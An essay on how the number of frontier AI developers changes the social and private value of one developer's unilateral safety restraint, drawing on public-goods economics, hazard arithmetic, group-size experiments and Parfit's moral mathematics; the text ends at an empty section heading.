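# How the number of frontier AI developers changes the value of one developer's safety restraint

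## Frontier developers, restraint and how its value is measured

A frontier AI developer is an organisation whose best models are at, or within a stated number of months of, the most capable in existence. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google meet almost any version of this definition in late 2026, and a looser version includes half a dozen more organisations, several of them Chinese. Occasionally a frontier developer takes a safety step that sets it back, such as delaying a training run or withholding a finished model, without any agreement that the others will do the same. The effect of this unilateral restraint depends on how many other organisations are building similar systems and what they do next.

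Suppose a developer could train its next model now or wait six weeks and spend the time on better security. If it has one rival, and the two make up the whole frontier, it accounts for something like half of the risk. If it has nine rivals, it accounts for perhaps a tenth, and the chance that at least one rival is less than six weeks behind is much greater. Anthropic made a decision of this kind in November 2026, when it put off the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, according to a passage by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, that StanislavKrym (2026) quotes in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*.

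Assessments of one developer's restraint in a crowded field are usually pessimistic. According to Fudan University's account of one proposal for a joint pause, a laboratory that halts alone falls behind technically and commercially and does not get the safety it sought. This may be right, but it combines a claim about what the developer loses with a claim about everyone's risk. As the number of developers grows, the two need not worsen at the same rate. Separating them requires a few terms from economics.

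### Terms from economics

A lower risk of AI catastrophe is a public good. Everyone benefits, including companies that did nothing to reduce the risk, and one person's safety doesn't reduce anyone else's. Public goods tend to be undersupplied because each potential contributor would rather others contributed instead.

A common-pool resource, such as a fishery, is also open to all, but each user's take leaves less for the rest. The patience of the public and of governments is a similar resource for frontier AI developers, since they all rely on it and one firm's accident could exhaust it for everyone. When a fishing boat stays in harbour, other boats can catch the fish it leaves. Similarly, a developer that makes its customers wait six weeks gives rivals a chance to take them, but one that makes its own model safer leaves nothing for rivals to take.

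An externality is an effect of a decision on people who had no part in making it. Most of the harm from an AI catastrophe would fall on people outside the company that caused it, so they would also get most of the benefit of preventing one.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each party, such that no party would do better by changing its own choice alone. Suppose there are two developers, and each one that waits loses 3 units of profit but lowers risk enough to make every developer, itself included, 2 units better off. If both wait, each gains 4 and loses 3, for a net gain of 1. But whatever the other does, a developer gains only 2 from its own waiting and loses 3, so neither waits and both end with zero. This is the only equilibrium. If waiting cost only 1 unit, both would wait, even without an agreement or goodwill. Self-interest can therefore produce some restraint, but only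 up to the point where more restraint stops benefiting the developer itself, and the benefit to everyone else usually continues well beyond that point.

Hazard is a rate of catastrophe. It is convenient because, unlike probability, it can be added up over time and across developers. A total hazard H gives a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e^(−H). If two developers each run a hazard of 0.05 over some period, their total hazard is 0.10, and the probability of catastrophe is about 9.5 percent. Adding hazards across developers assumes that their accidents are independent, which would not hold if every model shared a flaw.

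### Kinds of restraint, and who gains from them

Delaying training postpones the arrival of a more capable system. This affects every risk the system would bring, including the theft of its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and anything that goes wrong inside the company before release. Delay also reduces the developer's lead, which is how far ahead it is, in time, of the next developer. The developer can't wait longer than its lead without being passed.

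Withholding or limiting release restricts who can use a model, but the model still exists. Amodei said at the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic held back the first version of Claude for about six months because it was unsure how safe it was. Its later restrictions are narrower. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes a single model with two names. Fable has safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology and is open to everyone, while organisations working in those fields have to apply for Mythos.

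Rivals also learn less from a model that its developer doesn't release. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, give the example of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. OpenAI kept quiet about its methods, but the release in September 2024 showed that the approach could work at scale, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model four months later. Researchers had long been speculating about similar approaches, so withholding o1 would have delayed rivals, but probably not by much.

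Spending more on safeguards need not slow development, although it takes researchers and computing power that could be used elsewhere. Much of this work is still voluntary. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) counted 12 companies that published or updated frontier safety frameworks in 2025. These documents set out how a company will manage the risks of more capable models. Only a few jurisdictions had begun to turn such practices into law.

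Any of these steps can benefit the developer, the industry or society, but not always all three. The developer gains if it avoids an accident, a lawsuit or a theft. The industry gains if its firms avoid the backlash from such an accident. Society gains if overall risk is still lower after rivals respond. For example, a company that refuses to sell a dangerous product protects its reputation even if a competitor sells the same thing a week later, but society gains only a week's delay. Whether restraint is effective or pointless can therefore depend on whose benefit is measured.

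### The change in total risk

For society, the accounting starts from one line:

change in total risk = direct effect + effect of rivals' responses

The change in total hazard is ΔH = −a + r, where a is the cut in the developer's own hazard and r is the total resulting change in rivals' hazards. r is positive if rivals expand or speed up, which offsets part of the cut, and negative if they follow the developer's example, which adds to the cut.

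Let ΔP be the amount by which a developer's restraint lowers the probability of catastrophe, D the harm a catastrophe would do, s the fraction of that harm the developer counts as its own, and c what the developer loses through restraint. Ignoring reputation, restraint is worthwhile for the developer when s × D × ΔP is greater than c. It is worthwhile for society when D × ΔP is greater than society's loss, which differs from c. For example, c includes sales that pass to a rival, which are not a loss to society, but it includes little of what society loses when a useful medicine arrives six weeks late.

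An example with invented figures shows how the number of developers matters. Suppose the six-week delay cuts the developer's own hazard by 0.005, and each rival responds by the same small amount however many rivals there are.

| What each rival does | Change in total hazard, one rival | Change in total hazard, nine rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.0050 | −0.0050 |
| Hurries, adding 0.0005 | −0.0045 | −0.0005 |
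| Follows suit, cutting 0.0005 | −0.0055 | −0.0095 |

Restraint has both its lowest and its highest value in the nine-rival column. More rivals make the total response larger, whether it offsets the developer's restraint or adds to it, so having nine rivals makes restraint nearly worthless in one case and almost doubles its value in another. These results depend heavily on the assumption of equal responses. If the nine rivals compete for the same customers, they will split whatever the developer gives up, and the total response may be no larger than a single rival's.

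The response can also outweigh the direct effect. Roger Dearnaley, in a comment on StanislavKrym's post, supposes that things have about an 80 percent chance of going right if Anthropic moves quickly and about 60 percent if anyone else in the race does. Those chances correspond to hazards of 0.22 and 0.51, so Anthropic would more than double the hazard by stepping aside. The percentages are one commenter's illustration, and they concern stopping outright, whereas six weeks of restraint would give a rival far less to take over. Still, the example shows that the effect of restraint depends on which developer takes over as well as on how many could.

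The number of frontier developers, n, can affect each part of this sum separately. It affects the size of a relative to the total. It affects r by changing how many firms can take up what one developer gives up and how much pressure each of them is under to hurry. It affects c because a developer loses more by pausing when several firms are close enough to overtake it. It also affects the chance of making r negative by agreement, since ten parties are less likely to agree than two.

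The benchmark for unilateral restraint is a common rule that binds every developer equally, so no rival is free to speed up. A safety measure can start as one company's policy and then become a proposal for all of them. Anthropic committed on its own to embedded evaluators with employee-like access, and Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, notes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence advocated similar steps across the industry.

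### Counting the developers

The number of frontier developers, n, depends on how far behind the leader a developer can be and still count, though the discussion so far has taken n as given. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI capability, combines results from many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In its spring 2026 comparison, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored about 159. Google, Anthropic and Meta each had a model within five points of that score, and three Chinese developers, Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai, each had one within ten. Among these developers alone, doubling the cutoff from five points to ten raises n from four to seven.

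The right cutoff depends on the purpose. Only close rivals matter for lost business, because a customer who will not wait six weeks for a better model is likely to turn to one that is nearly as good. But if a danger begins at a fixed level of ability, every developer that will ever reach that level counts, and a lag only affects when it gets there. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a case from October 2026 in which GLM-5.3, a Z.ai model some months behind the leaders, turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the update, at roughly $1,000 each.

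GLM-5.3 complicates the count again because it is an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. The AI Security Institute's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) points out that users can strip the safeguards from such a model and that its developer cannot recall it. One open release therefore creates many independent decision-makers, none of whom has to follow the developer's policy. Developers abroad may also face different laws and pressures, so a company cannot assume that they will respond to its restraint as a domestic competitor would.

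Then there is evenness. Ten developers of equal weight are a different field from one giant and nine small firms. The effective number of competitors captures this by dividing one by the sum of the squared shares:

effective number = 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²)

For four developers with shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent, the squared shares are 0.16, 0.09, 0.04 and 0.01. They sum to 0.30, and one divided by 0.30 is about 3.3. Four equal developers would give 4. One developer with 55 percent and nine others with 5 percent each give about 3.1, so by this measure a field of ten can be more concentrated than a field of four. Economists call the sum of the squared shares the Herfindahl–Hirschman index and use it to judge mergers.

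The choice of share matters as much as the formula. Suppose the percentages 40, 30, 20 and 10 are shares of revenue, and the smallest firm is careless enough to create four times as much hazard per dollar as each of the others. Its share of the hazard then equals the largest firm's, and the effective number rises from 3.3 to about 3.8. Questions about risk call for shares of hazard, though nobody can measure them well. The formula doesn't help with an agreement that needs every signature, because even a firm with 5 percent of the market can block it by refusing to sign.

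### The field in late 2026

Three American companies are close together at the frontier. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra level at 169 on Epoch's index in October, with Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 166. This three-point gap is hard to convert into time. In May Epoch AI equated an 8-point gap with a four-month lag, which would make three points about six weeks. But OpenAI took eight and a half months to climb 8 points from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, and at that pace three points are about three months. Amodei's estimate that US frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" fits either figure. A six-week delay is therefore between half of the gap and all of it.

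The ranking of the leading models changes over time and varies by subject. Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra led the index by November. When GPT-6 Astra ranked first overall, Lee reported in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that it trailed Claude Fable 5.1 by three points in software engineering.

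How far others trail these three depends heavily on how the gap is measured. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured the lag as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. The table lists those results alongside others from 2026.

| Date | What was compared | Lag of the best open-weight models | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | General capability, average since January | 4 months | Epoch AI |
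| July | Offensive cyber tasks | 4–7 months | AI Security Institute |
| September | Visual reasoning about furniture assembly | About 7 months | Epoch AI |
| October | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months | Epoch AI |
| 3 December | General capability, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days | Raschka |
| 3 December | General capability, Amazon's Ergo (best US open-weight model) | 177 days | Raschka |

Part of the spread comes from timing. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and the lag grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. More of the spread probably comes from what the tests measure. *How far behind are open models?*, an undated analysis of 17 benchmarks, found open models 4 to 6 months behind on tests with public questions and 8 to 10 months behind on tests with private questions, which developers cannot train for. The gap in hacking ability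 was wide in July. Shen (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reported that Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, scored 32.2 percent, against an average of 76.2 percent for top US models.

The same developer can look like a leader on a general index. Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the testing firm Artificial Analysis scored the model at 55 in October, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and ahead of GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, both at 53. Amodei gives a looser estimate, that US companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of China. All these comparisons use released models, and Raschka cautions that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

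So the count for December 2026 runs from two to about ten, depending on the cutoff. Anthropic and OpenAI share the top of Epoch's index. A cutoff of about three months adds Google and, on general tests, makes Moonshot a borderline case. A six-month cutoff adds Amazon, barely, and plausibly Meta, Alibaba, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Xiaomi, for which the recent evidence is thinner. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) lists Meta, DeepSeek and Xiaomi among the developers whose models Kimi had just overtaken. When Anthropic decided to wait, it had one rival by the strictest of these standards and about nine by the loosest.

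## A smaller share of a shared risk

In the simplest case, a developer's rivals don't react to its restraint, and the total hazard is the sum of the developers' individual hazards. Suppose each of n developers has a hazard of 0.1 over some period, and one of them leaves the frontier.

If that developer is the only one, the total hazard falls from 0.1 to zero and the probability of catastrophe falls by 9.5 percentage points. With three developers, the hazard falls from 0.3 to 0.2 and the probability falls by 7.8 points, from 25.9 to 18.1 percent. With ten, the hazard falls from 1.0 to 0.9 and the probability falls by 3.9 points, from 63.2 to 59.3 percent.

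One of ten developers has a tenth of the hazard, yet its withdrawal does about two-fifths as much good as a lone developer's. For a developer with hazard h, the cut is:

fall in probability = (1 − e^(−h)) × e^(−(n−1)h)

The first factor is the probability that this developer causes a catastrophe, which is 9.5 percent regardless of the number of developers. The second is the probability that no other developer causes one, which matters because withdrawal helps only if the catastrophe would not have happened anyway. That probability is 100 percent with no rivals, 82 percent with two and 41 percent with nine.

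Rivals therefore reduce the effect of withdrawal only to the extent that they are dangerous themselves. If each developer's hazard is 0.001, withdrawal cuts the probability of catastrophe by 0.100 percentage points when the developer is alone and by 0.099 points when it is one of ten. If each developer's hazard is 0.5, the cut drops from 39 points to 0.4, because the other nine would almost certainly cause a catastrophe anyway. These figures apply to a catastrophe that can happen only once. For smaller accidents that can recur, one withdrawal prevents an average of 0.1 accidents, however many rivals there are.

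So far, we have assumed that each new firm adds its own hazard. Suppose instead that the industry's total hazard is 0.3 however many firms there are, and that each firm contributes an equal share.

| Number of developers | Cut from one withdrawal, hazard of 0.1 each | Cut from one withdrawal, industry hazard of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.5 points | 25.9 points |
| 3 | 7.8 points | 7.8 points |
| 10 | 3.9 points | 2.3 points |

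The two columns match at three developers, where each developer has a hazard of 0.1 and the total is 0.3. They differ elsewhere because the first column keeps the developer's own hazard at 0.1 as the total grows with the number of developers. In the second column, the total stays at 0.3 and the developer's share shrinks, so a lone developer that withdraws removes the whole 0.3, while one of ten removes only 0.03.

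The source of the danger determines which column is closer to the truth. If the danger comes from the existence of powerful models, as with theft of the weights or an accident during training, each new developer adds another hazard. If it comes from use, and customers make the same number of dangerous requests however many companies serve them, new developers mostly divide an existing hazard. The real risk is probably a mixture of the two.

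The effect of one developer's withdrawal also depends on how many others have already withdrawn. With ten developers at 0.1 each, the first to withdraw cuts the probability by 3.9 percentage points and the last by 9.5. A shared rule that stopped all ten would cut it by 63.2 points, about sixteen times as much as the first withdrawal.

### The developer's share of the harm

These figures measure the effect on total risk, which is what society cares about. The developer's own gain also depends on s, the fraction of the harm it counts as its own, and s may fall as more developers enter the field.

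Suppose a catastrophe would cost the industry 100 units of future profit through bans and lost trust, split equally among the firms. If each developer has a hazard of 0.1, a lone developer that withdraws saves itself an expected 9.5 units, before counting what it gives up by leaving. One of three developers saves 2.6 units, and one of ten saves 0.39. Going from one developer to ten reduces the effect of one withdrawal on total risk by a factor of about 2.5, and the developer's own gain by a factor of about 25. If the industry's total hazard is instead fixed at 0.3, these factors are about 11 and 115.

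Dilution refers to both of these declines, in the developer's share of the risk and in its share of the harm. The second decline does not reduce the harm to society, which loses as much in a catastrophe whether three companies or ten share the industry's part of the loss. A developer in a field of ten can therefore have almost no selfish reason for restraint, even though its restraint would still be worth a great deal to everyone else.

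Some of the harm to a developer doesn't shrink when it has more competitors. It would still pay the whole fine for its own accident, and its employees and their families would be as exposed to a global catastrophe with ten developers as with two. Only a fixed loss split across the industry, such as from a moratorium or a collapse in public trust, becomes smaller for each firm as the number of firms grows.

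### Where self-interest stops

Most restraint is partial, so the more useful question is how much of it a self-interested developer will choose. Let G be the total amount that all developers spend on safety, b(G) the benefit of that total to each of them, and c the cost of one unit of spending. A developer that spends one more unit gains b′(G), the extra benefit from that unit, and pays c. It keeps going while b′(G) is larger than c and stops when

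b′(G) = c

The number of developers does not appear in this condition. But each extra unit benefits all n of them, so if they chose jointly they would continue until

n × b′(G) = c

If b = 10 ln G, where ln is the natural logarithm, the extra benefit is 10/G, which shrinks as G grows. With c = 1, self-interested developers stop at a total of 10, while the joint optimum for n developers is 10n. A lone developer therefore spends the optimal 10. Three developers also spend 10 in total when the optimum is 30, and ten spend 10 when it is 100.

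In this example, adding developers does not reduce total spending on safety, but each developer spends less and the total falls further short of what would be best for all of them. If one developer spends more than its share, the others cut back until the total is 10 again. This reaction by rivals is a version of the replacement problem.

This result assumes that every developer gets the full benefit of total safety spending, as it would from avoiding a disaster that hurts everyone. If the benefit is instead a fixed sum of industry profit that the firms divide, each receives (10 ln G)/n and stops adding to safety spending once the total reaches 10/n. Three developers then spend 3.3 in total and ten spend only 1, while the joint optimum stays at 10. More developers therefore means less total safety spending if newcomers reduce the benefit each existing developer receives. Otherwise, each developer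 spends less but the total stays the same.

The logarithm also builds in the assumption that each further unit of spending buys less safety than the one before, whereas in the earlier arithmetic the last of ten withdrawals prevented more than the first. Both can be true, because the first money a company spends on safety probably removes the most hazard, but a given cut in hazard prevents more when little other hazard remains.

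### Olson and the size of groups

Mancur Olson, an American economist, made the best-known argument about group size in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). *Provision of Collective Goods As a Function of Group Size* (Chamberlin, 1974) separates two claims in it, that a larger group falls further short of the best amount of a collective good and that it provides less of the good in absolute terms. Olson conflated the two when he wrote "the larger the group, the less it will further its common interest".

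The logarithm example supports the first claim but contradicts the second, since the total stays at 10. Chamberlin rejects the second claim for public goods. In the same year, McGuire's *Group Size, Group Homogeneity, and the Aggregate Provision* (1974) modelled contributions to a public good when each person takes the others' contributions as given. Okuguchi's *Utility function, group size, and the aggregate provision* (1984) showed that the total in McGuire's model rises with the number of people, under a reasonable assumption about their preferences.

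A small change to the example shows why. Suppose each developer has a budget of 20 to divide between safety and its products and values the two equally, so that its benefit is ln(product spending) + ln G. When others spend on safety, a developer can spend less for the same total, and it puts part of the saving into products and part back into safety. A lone developer spends 10 on safety, three spend 15 between them, and ten spend about 18, but the joint optimum is again 10, 30 and 100. Total safety spending grows with each new developer but never passes 20, so the gap between it and the optimum keeps widening.

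The sociologists Oliver and Marwell also thought that Olson's argument had misled people about large groups, which have more resources and more potential contributors. They thought the important question was whether a good has jointness of supply, meaning that it costs the same however many people share it. AI safety includes goods of both kinds. A method for detecting deception in a model costs about the same to invent whether two companies use it or ten, so a larger field has more firms that might pay for it. The total cost of protecting model weights from theft rises with the number of developers, because each has its own weights to protect.

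How steeply each firm's costs rise with its effort also matters. Esteban and Ray, in *Collective Action and the Group Size Paradox*, studied groups that lobby against each other for a prize, ranging from fully public to fully divisible. They found that if the cost of effort rises at least as steeply as the square of effort, larger groups are more effective however private the prize. If costs rise less steeply, larger groups still do better once the prize is public enough.

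A simpler version leaves out the competing groups. Suppose each unit of safety work brings the industry a benefit of 10, divided equally among its n firms, and a firm pays g²/2 to do g units. Each firm then stops at g = 10/n, so the industry does 10 units in total for any n. Dividing the benefit weakens each firm's motive, but spreading the work makes it cheaper, and here the two effects cancel out. Costs may rise this way for a laboratory that already employs most of the safety specialists it can find, but probably don't for one that can simply buy more computing power for testing.

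### Uneven groups

Developers also differ in how much they value safety, so the burden can fall on very few of them. Suppose one developer's benefit is 10 ln G and the other nine each have 9 ln G. The first wants a total of 10 and the others want a total of 9, so the first spends 10 and the others spend nothing. *Privately provided public goods in a large economy* (Andreoni, 1988) found a similar result in the standard model of charity, where the fraction of people who give falls to zero as the economy grows.

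Andreoni took this as evidence against the model, because it conflicts with even the broadest facts about charity. He concluded that people must also give for reasons other than altruism. A frontier developer might also have such reasons to invest in safety. For instance, its staff may want to work for a careful company, and the company keeps that benefit however much safety its rivals provide.

The standard model also leaves out the fact that AI developers create the hazard they are trying to reduce. Kotchen (2007), in *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods for Bads*, modelled people who give partly to make up for their own damage, as buyers of carbon offsets do. In that model, the average donation doesn't fall to zero as more people join the economy, because each new person brings damage to compensate for. The same would hold for a developer that felt responsible for its own hazard, but less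 so for one that saw safety as an industry-wide problem.

Uneven market shares can also make it worthwhile for one firm to fund safety alone. Olson called a group "privileged" if one member gains enough from a collective good to pay for all of it. Suppose a safety programme costs 12 units and is worth 30 to the industry, divided in proportion to market share. A firm with 55 percent of the market gains 16.5, so it would pay for the whole programme, and nine rivals with 5 percent each would gain 1.5 without paying. If ten firms had equal shares, each would gain only 3, so none would pay for the programme alone.

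Even then, only five of the ten need to fund the programme for those five to come out ahead, since each would pay 2.4 and gain 3. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* points out, a small subgroup may benefit from providing a good to the whole group, but it then has a collective action problem of its own. Here, each of the five would rather be among the five that don't pay. The leading developers of late 2026 look more like the equal case than the privileged one, since their models score so similarly.

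### Group size in the laboratory

Economists have tested these ideas on several thousand students. In the usual experiment, each player receives some tokens and chooses how many to keep and how many to put in a group account. A kept token earns a fixed sum for that player alone, while a token in the group account earns a smaller sum for every member, including the contributor. The marginal per capita return, or MPCR, is that smaller sum divided by the value of a kept token.

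With an MPCR of 0.3, a player who gives up a token worth 1 gets back 0.3, whether the group has four players or ten. The group as a whole gets 1.2 with four players and 3 with ten. As long as the MPCR is below 1, a selfish player gives nothing in a group of any size. These games therefore differ from the example with a total of 10, and anything the players give is more than a selfish player would give.

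*Group Size Effects in Public Goods Provision* (Isaac and Walker, 1988) compared groups of 4 and 10 at marginal per capita returns (MPCRs) of 0.3 and 0.75. *Group size and the voluntary provision of public goods* (Isaac, Walker and Williams, 1994) extended the comparison to groups of 40 and 100, in 87 experiments with 1,908 participants. In most of the experiments, the ten rounds took place over several weeks and participants could earn up to three points on a course grade. Participants who missed a round counted as giving nothing. Three 40-person sessions with cash rewards produced higher contributions than the sessions with grade rewards, so the use of grades does not explain why people in large groups gave so much.

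Nosenzo, Quercia and Sefton (2013), in *Cooperation in small groups*, studied the group sizes most relevant to frontier AI. They put 364 University of Nottingham students into groups of 2, 3, 4 or 8 for ten rounds, with 20 tokens a round and no communication. Weimann, Brosig-Koch and colleagues (2019), in *Public good provision by large groups*, connected laboratories at four German universities so that up to 100 people could play at once. Their two series of experiments had 5,160 participants and used MPCRs as low as 0.02, where a giver gets back two cents for each euro.

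The table shows average contributions over all rounds, as a percentage of the tokens players received. Nosenzo and his co-authors calculated the averages for the two older studies from the original data.

| Experiment | MPCR | Average contribution, by group size |
|---|---|---|
| Isaac and Walker | 0.30 | 4 players: 13%; 10 players: 29% |
| Isaac and Walker | 0.75 | 4 players: 50%; 10 players: 46% |
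| Isaac and colleagues | 0.30 | 4: 18%; 10: 26%; 40: 44%; 100: 40% |
| Isaac and colleagues | 0.75 | 4: 43%; 10: 44%; 40: 39%; 100: 38% |
| Nosenzo and colleagues | 0.30 | 4: 11%; 8: 23% |
| Nosenzo and colleagues | 0.75 | 2: 72%; 3: 55%; 4: 65%; 8: 49% |
| Weimann and colleagues | 0.04 | 30: 10%; 40: 16%; 60: 20%; 100: 23% |

At a low MPCR, larger groups gave more in all of these studies, apart from a small dip between 40 and 100 players. This is probably because a token does more good in a larger group but costs the giver the same. At an MPCR of 0.75, the older experiments found no clear effect of group size. In Nosenzo's study, the only one to include groups of fewer than four, larger groups gave less, although the trend was uneven.

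The larger groups were no less generous at the start. In the first round at an MPCR of 0.75, players in every group size gave between 71 and 77 percent. Pairs then kept their contributions fairly steady until the last round, while contributions in larger groups declined, fastest in groups of eight. One explanation that Nosenzo and colleagues discuss is the "bad apple", a player who never cooperates and whose example leads the others to give up. If one person in ten is like this, a pair has an 81 percent chance of containing none, and a group of eight has a 43 percent chance.

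All these comparisons hold the MPCR fixed as the group grows. That is appropriate if each developer's stake in avoiding a catastrophe doesn't depend on the number of developers. If newcomers take a share of a fixed industry benefit, the MPCR falls as the group grows, and the relevant comparison is between groups in which a contributed token produces the same total return for the group.

In Isaac and Walker's experiments, a contributed token earned the group 3 units in total, whether four players each received 0.75 or ten players each received 0.3. The average contribution was 50 percent with four players and 29 percent with ten. In the German experiments, a token earned 2 units in total, whether eight players each received 0.25 or 100 players each received 0.02. Contributions fell from 27 percent with eight players to 13 percent with 100. Spreading the same total benefit over more people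 therefore cut contributions by about half.

Most of that loss seems to happen while groups are still small. In the German experiments, contributions stayed at about 26 percent when the group doubled from 30 players to 60 and the MPCR halved from 0.12 to 0.06. In the American experiments, going from 40 players with an MPCR of 0.75 to 100 players with an MPCR of 0.3 made no clear difference. Growth from two AI developers to ten falls in the range where dividing the benefit probably matters most.

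Weimann and colleagues think contributions depend on how obvious it is to players that everyone gains if everyone gives. They measure this by subtracting 1/n, the lowest MPCR at which giving is worthwhile for the group, from the actual MPCR. The difference is 0.01 both for groups of 100 with an MPCR of 0.02 and for groups of 20 with an MPCR of 0.06, and these groups gave similar amounts, 13 and 12 percent. They conclude that Olson was too pessimistic about large groups. They are right that contributions didn't immediately collapse to zero, but groups of 60 and 100 with MPCRs of 0.02 and 0.04 gave only 3 to 8 percent by the last round, even though giving 100 percent was always best for the group.

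Contributions also depended on how long the players expected to continue. Isaac and colleagues ran two ten-person groups for 40 rounds, and contributions took all 40 to fall from 57.5 percent to 6.8 percent. A group with 60 rounds was still contributing 19 percent at the end. Frontier developers do not know which round will be their last, which might help them sustain restraint longer than students in a ten-round game.

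A small group of developers can also talk to each other, within the limits of competition law. Olson expected small groups to do well partly because their members know one another and can apply social pressure. Weimann and colleagues acknowledge that anonymous games without conversation are a poor test of this, and in other experiments face-to-face discussion raises contributions considerably. The laboratory results may therefore understate the advantage of having only a few developers.

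The games differ from AI development in several other ways. The players have equal stakes, and a bad round doesn't end the game for everyone. Most importantly, the games have no prize for being first. A player who keeps a token earns the same from it whatever the others do, whereas a developer that keeps training while its rivals wait may gain a lead, and with it customers and investment. When experimenters paid players by their rank within the group, giving them a reason to want the others to earn less, contributions fell sharply. So the experiments are reasonable evidence of how people respond to dilution by itself, but weak evidence of how much restraint competing companies will show.

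### From a small share to no value

Olson thought that a small enough contribution was pointless even for an unselfish person. He wrote that a man who tried to hold back a flood with a pail would seem "more of a crank than a saint". The same argument applied to AI is that a developer responsible for a tenth of the risk can do almost nothing about it, so its restraint is worthless to society as well as to itself.

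The philosopher Derek Parfit examined this kind of reasoning in "Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics", a chapter of *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In one example, a hundred people will die unless four rescuers all take part, and one of the four could instead go elsewhere and save fifty other people alone. If each rescuer is credited with a quarter of the lives saved, joining the mission saves only twenty-five people, so going elsewhere looks better. But if that rescuer leaves, the hundred die and only the fifty are saved. Parfit concludes that the benefit of an act is the difference it makes to what happens, and that an equal share of the total can be a bad guide to it.

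The same applies to the ten developers with a hazard of 0.1 each. If all ten withdrew, the probability of catastrophe would fall by 63.2 points. An equal share of that is 6.3 points, but one developer's withdrawal would lower the probability by 3.9 points if the others carry on and by 9.5 if they have all stopped.

Ten effects of 9.5 points add up to more than the 63.2 points available without any double counting, because each effect separately compares the outcome with what would have happened if one developer had acted differently. The blog post *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* gives an example from debating. If a speaker wins by two votes to one, the victory depends on each of the two judges in the majority, since either could have reversed it, and also on the speaker's own performance, so the effects add up to more than one victory.

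Parfit also rejects the idea that very small chances don't count. His example is a voter who has a one in a hundred million chance of deciding an American presidential election. With 200 million Americans, the expected benefit of the vote is twice what the better candidate's victory is worth to the average American, minus the effort of voting. Parfit accepts that this wouldn't make voting worthwhile for a selfish person, who counts only the benefit to themselves.

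A six-week delay that cuts one developer's hazard by 0.005 can be valued in the same way. In a field of ten developers with a total hazard of 1.0, it lowers the probability of catastrophe by about 0.18 percentage points. If the catastrophe would kill a million people, the delay saves about 1,800 lives in expectation. The same delay by a lone developer with a hazard of 0.1 would save about 4,500. The delay is worth less than half as much to society in the larger field, but 1,800 lives is still a lot for six weeks. The developer itself may receive almost none of this benefit, so it may choose not to wait even though waiting would do good.

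Some contributions may be too small for anyone to notice, even when they add up to serious harm. Shrader-Frechette (1987) agrees with Parfit that people should not ignore such effects when they affect many people, but finds Parfit's three main arguments for this "highly questionable". The dispute matters less for catastrophic risk, because a cut of 0.18 points is a small chance of preventing an enormous harm, and its value doesn't depend on whether anyone would notice it.

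One developer's restraint may also achieve nothing because a rival replaces the risk it removed. In another of Parfit's examples, four people can save a hundred trapped miners by standing on a platform, and five are available. If one of the five goes elsewhere and saves ten other people, the remaining four can still save the miners, so joining the rescue would have saved nobody extra. Similarly, if a rival trains an equally dangerous model that it would not otherwise have trained, and serves the customers that the careful developer turned away, the careful developer hasn't protected anyone. This is true even if the careful developer's share of the risk was large, because the rival's model replaces all of it.

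Parfit thinks an act can be wrong even if it makes no difference. If two people shoot a third at the same moment and either bullet alone would have been fatal, neither shot changes the outcome, but together the two commit murder. A developer could refuse on similar grounds to help build something dangerous. That might be a good reason to refuse, but the refusal wouldn't lower the risk.

Parfit imagines someone who can save either one person's life or another person's arm, and who knows that somebody else will certainly save the life if they don't. He says they should save the arm. By the same reasoning, a developer that wants to lower the shared risk, but whose rivals would replace anything it gave up, would choose precautions that those rivals can't undo, such as making its own models harder to steal.

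## When safety depends on the worst, the best or enough developers

In the spending examples above, safety depended on the sum of every developer's effort, so a unit of safety was worth the same whoever paid for it. Many safety problems work differently. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, showed that the amount of a public good can equal the smallest or largest contribution instead of the sum. Varian (2004), in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, applied these three rules to computer systems and illustrated them with the walls of a city. If everyone works on one wall, its strength depends on their total effort. If the wall's height varies, attackers come over the lowest stretch. If there are several walls, the city's protection depends on the highest one.

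Preventing theft of model weights depends largely on the developer with the worst security. If three companies hold equally dangerous models, a thief needs only one of them and will probably try the worst-guarded. Detecting deception in models depends more on the best developer, because once one company publishes a good method, the others can use it and a worse one adds little. Threshold goods need contributions from at least k of the n developers. For example, a scheme for reporting dangerous incidents might become the industry norm once six developers out of ten have joined.

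These classifications are open to dispute. If thieves choose targets more or less at random, every company's security matters and the hazards add up. A published safety method protects nobody until other developers spend money on using it, so a best-shot problem of discovery can become a weakest-link problem of adoption. Releasing a dangerous open-weight model is a weakest-link case if an attacker needs only one copy, but if the damage grows with the number of such models in circulation, later releases matter too.

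### When one careless developer is enough

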